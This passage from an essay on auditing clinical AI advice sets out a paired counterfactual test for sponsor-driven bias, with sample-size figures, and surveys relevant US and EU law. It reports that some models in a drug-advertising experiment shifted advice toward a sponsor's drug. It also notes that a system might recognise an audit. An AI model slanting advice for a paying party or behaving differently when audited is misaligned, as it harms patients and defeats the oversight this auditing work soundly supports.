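The counterfactual test becomes an audit when somebody runs it on enough cases. A simple design has four steps:

1. Clinicians write cases in which at least two options are defensible, and note which option benefits the other party.
2. The auditor runs each case twice, in random order, once with the party's stake in place and once without it, and changes nothing else.
3. People who don't know which run is which record whether the result favours that party's option. They look at the whole screen, including the order of the list, the filled-in quantity and the labels.
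4. The auditor counts the pairs that switched towards the party's option when the stake was present, $b$, and those that switched away from it, $c$.

With $n$ pairs, the shift is $(b-c)/n$. Some pairs will differ by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. If a share $d$ of pairs differ in either direction, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level takes about

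$$n \approx \frac{8d}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. For a shift of five percentage points, $\delta = 0.05$:

| Pairs that differ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 320 |
| 20% | 640 |
| 50% | 1,600 |

The last row shows what the auditor would need if the system answered almost at random. The auditor can roughly estimate how much the answers vary by running 50 cases twice with no changes.

Suppose the auditor runs 640 pairs, of which 80 switch towards the sponsor's drug and 48 away from it. The shift is 32/640, or five points. To see whether chance could explain it, compute

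$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{32^2}{128}=8,$$

which is well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number. If a quarter of ordinary cases are close calls, and the stake shifts the answers in those by 20 points but doesn't affect the rest, a random sample of cases would show an average shift of five points. An auditor who tested only the close calls could detect the 20-point shift with about 100 pairs, even if the answers were highly variable.

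Removing the stake for comparison is hard unless it is in the input or system prompt, where an auditor can delete the advertisement or instruction. If the stake influenced training, a fair comparison requires a second model trained without it, which only the owner can build, at great expense. If it influenced which version managers released, rerunning the system will not reveal it, so the auditor needs the records of that decision. Auditors should also mix test cases with ordinary queries, in case the system can recognise an audit, and should audit adaptive systems repeatedly.

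An audit that finds no shift in the advice can still have missed a small one. If 20% of pairs differ, detecting a shift of one percentage point would take 16,000 pairs. Finding a shift doesn't prove wrongdoing, since an audit of the antibiotic prompt *should* find that other patients' interests change the advice.

The drug-advertising experiment used essentially this comparison and distinguished the models that shifted from those that didn't, which is good evidence that the method can work. There is much less reason to think that companies will volunteer. To monitor harm to users, Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial relationship with the developer, can see its training data and costs, and may publish what they find. An auditor of clinical advice would need the same independence.

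### What the law covers in late 2026

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept anything of value in return for ordering or recommending something that a federal health programme, such as Medicare, pays for. Prosecutors used it against Practice Fusion. The statute covers the payment, regardless of what the software is designed to maximise. An insurer that tunes a program to lower its own spending hasn't paid anyone for a recommendation. The statute also exempts properly reported discounts, so a hospital can probably configure its AI assistant to favour a discounted drug.

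In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the FDA's rules on devices. Broadly, the software must serve health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's guidance on how it applies the exemption, revised in January 2026, is now more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. None of these conditions concerns who gains from the advice, so a program that recommends a sponsor's pill for accurate, checkable reasons could meet them. Software for patients doesn't qualify for the exemption, but whether it is a device at all depends on its intended use, which depends largely on what its maker claims for it.

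A federal rule on certified health record systems comes closer to requiring disclosure of a tool's objective. Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive tool with such a system has had to let users look up 31 facts about the tool, including who funded its development, what its output represents and how it was tested for fairness. Under such a rule, a doctor could have looked up the care management score and learned that it predicted spending. But the rule requires only disclosure, and a tool that the hospital buys elsewhere or builds itself can be exempt from most of it. In December 2025, the office responsible for the rule proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation.

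Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 on chatbots that offer something like therapy. The supplier must clearly label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose any sponsorship. It may not use what someone types to choose which products to advertise to them or how to present the advertisements. The law doesn't stop the supplier from tuning the chatbot to keep people talking, and it doesn't apply to a blood pressure app.

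Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if these appreciably impair informed choice and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies if distortion is either the objective or the effect, so of these five laws it comes closest to covering an objective. But the harm threshold is high, and a slant that leaves each patient 0.02 worse off might never count as significant harm, even across a million patients. According to the Act's preamble, lawful medical treatment and ordinary lawful advertising are not in themselves manipulation. The Act also treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight, but these duties do not apply yet.

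| Law | What it mainly covers | Does it cover the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| US Anti-Kickback Statute | A payment for orders or recommendations | Only as evidence of what the payment was for |
| FDA guidance on decision support | A device, defined partly by its maker's claims | No |
| US rule on source information | Facts a record company must show users | Partly, by revealing what a tool predicts and who funded it |
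| Utah's chatbot law | Advertising in mental health chatbots | Only the use of conversations to target advertisements |
| EU AI Act | Harmful manipulation and, later, high-risk devices | Yes, but only if significant harm is likely |

Suppose the woman with a blood pressure of 148 over 92 lives in Ohio and asks a general chatbot what to do. The chatbot's maker takes no money from drug companies, says the product isn't for diagnosis or treatment, and chooses each new version by how many users return the next day. None of the five laws covers choosing versions this way. They also don't cover a hospital that raises its alert threshold to save on appointments, or an insurer that tunes its software to reduce its own costs and keeps the savings.

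American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that promised independent advice and then sold influence over it would be taking a legal risk. But a company that never mentions what it optimises for has not made that promise.
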